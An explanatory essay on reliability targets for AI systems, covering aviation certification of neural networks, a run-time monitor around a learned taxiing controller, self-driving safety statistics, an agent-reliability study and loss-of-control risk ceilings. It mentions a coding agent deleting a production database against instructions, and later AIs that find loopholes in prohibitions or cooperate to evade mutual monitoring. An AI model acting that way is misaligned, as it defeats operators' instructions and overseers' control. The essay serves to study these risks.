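According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising that draft's opening chapters, the draft would let regulators set the level one step lower than usual for a system that makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The existing method considers only the harm a failure would do, not the accidents the system prevents.

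The FAA started from individual projects instead. Its first test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore bad advice. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun alerts as a likely first approval in Europe, followed by traffic detection.

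The FAA also worries that the new standard focuses on how engineers develop a network rather than how the finished network performs. It wants manufacturers to specify the network's expected error, how confident they are in its output, and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly. Rushby similarly complained that nobody has connected the work required for conventional software to a failure rate. The FAA's approach would at least produce numbers, but testing can support only modest claims about reliability.

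### A simple monitor around a learned controller

Designers can avoid having to trust the network by putting a small, conventional program in charge of it. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Suppose a network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway:

1. The network looks at each picture and sends a steering command.
2. A monitor works out the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, without using the camera.
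3. If the aircraft gets too close to the edge, or is heading for it too fast to turn back, the monitor disconnects the network.
4. A simple program applies the brakes.

If the network steers dangerously once in 1,000 hours, testers can confirm that rate with about 4,600 hours of driving without such an error. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that the monitor contains a serious fault, Littlewood and Rushby's formula gives an upper limit of 10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour. This equals the maximum rate allowed for a hazardous condition, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to understand the network's weights. It must still allow for mistakes that affect both the network and the monitor, such as a wrong map of the taxiway, and for hardware failures in the monitor.

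The design works here because a short rule can define the danger, other sensors can detect it, and stopping is safe. An aircraft can't safely stop in the air, so it needs a backup that can keep flying. The F-16 fighter has had such a monitor since 2014, though it checks a human pilot's flying rather than an AI system's. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software rolls it upright, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

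The same design is much harder to apply to a car in traffic. A monitor that has to recognise a child behind a parked van needs a perception system almost as complicated as the one it is checking. A monitor using simple radar could brake for any solid object ahead, but it might also brake for harmless ones, and sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous.

Guidance for conventional software gives manufacturers credit for a strictly checked monitor, but regulators may not give that credit when the main channel is a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA won't initially lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system. According to the committee's presentation, the new standard can't be used if the hazard assessment leads to anything above level C.

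### How many miles must a self-driving car drive?

In a footnote to its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation for putting them on the market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the rules in March but left the footnote in place.

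Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the average speed of 25 mph that Kalra and Paddock assumed, this is about 2.7 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, so a car that met the EU's figure would be nearly three times as safe as those drivers. The table gives their results at 95% confidence.

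| What the test should show | Using deaths | Using reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Showing with the same confidence that the cars meet the EU's figure would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 750 million miles.

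Waymo, the American robotaxi company, now has enough miles for some of these comparisons. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause roughly 200 reported injuries over that distance, so chance can't explain such a large gap. The result is still uncertain, because Waymo did the analysis itself and had to decide which human drivers were comparable.

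The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average rate for American drivers, 270 million miles would result in about three deaths, which is too few for a precise comparison. A self-driving car could also avoid ordinary collisions better than people do but have a rare fault that kills.

California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo has much less experience on freeways than on city streets. The company said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. By 30 November it had issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops, and one still had no fix. Every car with the same software may misread the same kind of closure, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

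European regulators have been more cautious about how many vehicles they allow. Under a scheme that began in 2022, a manufacturer can register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year. The March amendment made unlimited sales possible only for cars that park themselves. These may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anything in their path. At that speed, stopping is nearly always a safe and simple fallback.

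### How reliable are AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, editing files or changing a booking. It usually works under less supervision than a chatbot, and its mistakes can do more damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

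They argue that an average success rate hides too much, and borrow four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering, with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? |
| Robustness | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Does it still succeed when conditions change? |
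| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | How often does it break a rule, and how bad is the result? |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

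Over 24 months of releases, agents' overall reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which answers were wrong. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations did little harm. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

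These results don't mean that agents fail nearly as often as they did two years earlier. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, and the researchers designed their reliability score to be separate from it. Their formula for consistency of results, for example, is

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is an agent's success rate on one task. An agent that solves half the tasks every time and the other half never scores a perfect 1. An agent that solves every task 90% of the time scores only 0.64, though it fails a fifth as often. In most other industries, engineers would call the second agent more reliable.

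Their safety score also gives severity much less weight than aviation does. A high-severity violation counts four times as much as a low-severity one, so serious harm on 1% of tasks gives the same score as slight harm on 4%. The FAA's scale allows minor failures to happen a million times as often as catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averaging can hide rare disasters, so they keep safety out of the overall score.

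Neither benchmark is large enough to show high reliability. If an agent succeeded in all 825 attempts on GAIA, five at each of 165 tasks, the zero-failure formula would show with 99% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about one task in 180. With five attempts at each of the 26 tasks on τ-bench, the limit would be about one in 28. Even these figures overstate what the benchmarks can show, because repeating a task is not the same as trying a new one. Several stronger models have appeared since the study, but the same limits would apply to them on these benchmarks.

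Rabanser and colleagues recommend that requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable if nobody does. As with pilots, somebody has to show that the person checking will notice mistakes in time.

### Nines over a long task

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If every step has to succeed, each succeeds with probability s, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps is

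P(success) = s^n

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each additional nine lets an agent work about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that data on agents roughly fit a constant chance of failure per unit of work. If so, an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person eight hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. If Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same amount of work, raising the agent's success rate on the eight-hour tasks from 50% to 99% would take nearly twice that amount.

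The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, which is often untrue. An agent that writes a program can run it, see the error and try again. If a check catches a share c of the mistakes, and the agent can undo and correct them, the chance that an error gets through at each step falls to about

(1 − s) × (1 − c)

If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a check catches 90% of its mistakes, an error gets through once in 1,000 steps on average. The check raises the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 37% to 90%. Checking the finished work can help even more. An agent writing a mathematical proof may make thousands of false starts, but a proof checker rejects them all, and only the final version has to be right.

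Retrying helps only if the agent might do better the next time. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time, but one always solves the same 80% of tasks, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. With three attempts and a perfect check, the first still solves 80% of tasks, but the second solves 99.2%. If they must instead get the same task right three days running, with nobody checking, the first succeeds on 80% of tasks and the second on only 51%. Inconsistency is therefore a serious fault in an unsupervised agent, but it can be an advantage when a good check identifies failures so the agent can retry.

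Some mistakes, such as deleting a database or sending a wrong payment, can't be undone by a second attempt. For actions like these, designers can use a simple monitor like the one on the taxiway, such as a program that blocks any payment above £1,000 until a person approves it. The monitor can't judge whether a smaller payment is sensible, but it limits the loss from each one.

### A ceiling on catastrophe

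Some researchers have proposed numerical limits for a much larger failure, in which advanced AI escapes human control or causes human extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a ceiling of about one in 100 million per year. That is roughly 10^-12 per hour, a thousand times stricter than the limit for one catastrophic condition on an airliner. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to

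8 × 10^9 × 10^-8 = 80 expected deaths per year

The number looks less extreme in this form. A looser limit of one in a million per year would keep each person's risk at the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, but it would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year. It also wouldn't account for the value of everyone who might have lived later.

In 2025 Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a highly capable AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark's own estimate of the constant was about 90%.

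The gap between that estimate and the proposed ceilings partly reflects disagreement about the danger, but it also shows how little evidence the estimates rest on. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk of core damage using records of failed pumps and valves, but no comparable records exist for losing control of an AI more capable than people. Testing can't provide the evidence either, because showing that the risk is below 10^-8 per year with 99% confidence would take 460 million years without a catastrophe. Anyone who claims such a figure must therefore rely on an argument and be almost certain that it contains no mistake.

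In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that figure to help set thresholds for what a model can do. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the model's capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk. A company might, for example, require stronger safeguards once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

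Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built their safety frameworks around capability thresholds, and no major developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. Legislators have not set one either. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage from one incident, but it sets no permitted probability. Three leading proposals in the US Congress, which Transformer compared in December 2026, would let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones, leaving officials to judge how much danger is too much.

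AI laws have so far defined how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe but, unlike aviation rules, have not limited how often one may happen. A numerical limit that nobody can check might give false comfort, but without a limit, two officials could both follow the law and reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

### What high-reliability engineering takes for granted

AI companies could adopt the methods engineers use for aircraft and spacecraft, with or without a numerical reliability target. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 and 2022 that they should, and that researchers worried about extinction were wrong to reject these methods. He wanted hundreds of pages of specifications that set out behaviour and acceptable error for each use.

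Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes worked for several years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance and a sensor for a probe that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. He says that such projects depend on three kinds of knowledge:

1. Engineers know exactly what the system should do in every situation they care about.
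2. They know the environment it will face, including temperatures, vibrations and possible attackers.
3. They understand how it works well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts.

Tests then mainly check that understanding. Engineers compare many measurements with their predictions, and a mismatch can reveal something they overlooked even if the part passes the test. This is how the solar probe's sensor could work the first time, although nobody could test it inside the Sun's atmosphere beforehand.

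Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of work that people do, would meet none of these conditions. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could do things its makers hadn't thought of, in a world that might have changed greatly since they tested the AGI.

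He still considers this kind of engineering the minimum for a reasonable chance, because once AGIs can spread and gain power that people can't take back, people might not recover from the first serious failure. But he doesn't know how to apply it. He guesses that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, and he thinks AI companies have neither the culture nor the time for such work.

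Today's systems meet the three conditions to different degrees. Engineers can describe the job and surroundings of a network that recommends cruising altitudes, but not how its weights produce an answer. A robotaxi's surroundings are harder to list, as the freeway closures showed. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account has a much less definite job. Engineers don't understand the mechanism of any of these systems. The monitor on the taxiway works without that understanding by relying heavily on the other two conditions.

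One objection is that makers need only specify what the AI must not do, such as breaking the law. Byrnes replies that a clever AI will find loopholes in any list of literal prohibitions. If the AI followed the spirit of the prohibitions instead, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough, but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI would obey it. His reply is persuasive for broad rules like "obey the law", but some narrow prohibitions are easy to enforce from outside the AI. A bank can enforce a payment limit in its own software regardless of the agent's goals, as long as the agent can't get around the bank.

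A reader of Byrnes's essay proposed applying reliability methods to small tasks first, such as making a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that is 99.99% reliable there may still crash at high speed in cold rain. He expects a large gap between testing and real use even if AI improves gradually, because nobody can safely test what millions of highly capable AIs would do with real power.

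Another reader pointed out that companies will run many AIs. If 99.9% of them behave well, they might watch the rest, much as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. This depends on the AIs failing independently, but copies of one model share weights and training, so they may well fail together, as programs written by a single model often did. Models from different companies would probably differ more, but they learn from much of the same text. Unlike broken computers, AIs that could communicate might also cooperate with each other.

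Another suggestion, which draws on Leveson's work, is for engineers to identify the few outcomes they can't accept and keep the system out of states that could lead to them. This requires much less knowledge than specifying everything an AI should do, and it suits systems that people can stop without harm. Stopping an agent that books flights, like turning a railway signal red, makes people wait but hurts nobody. If AIs were running hospitals and power grids, people might depend on them too heavily to switch them off, and designers would need a backup that could keep those services going.
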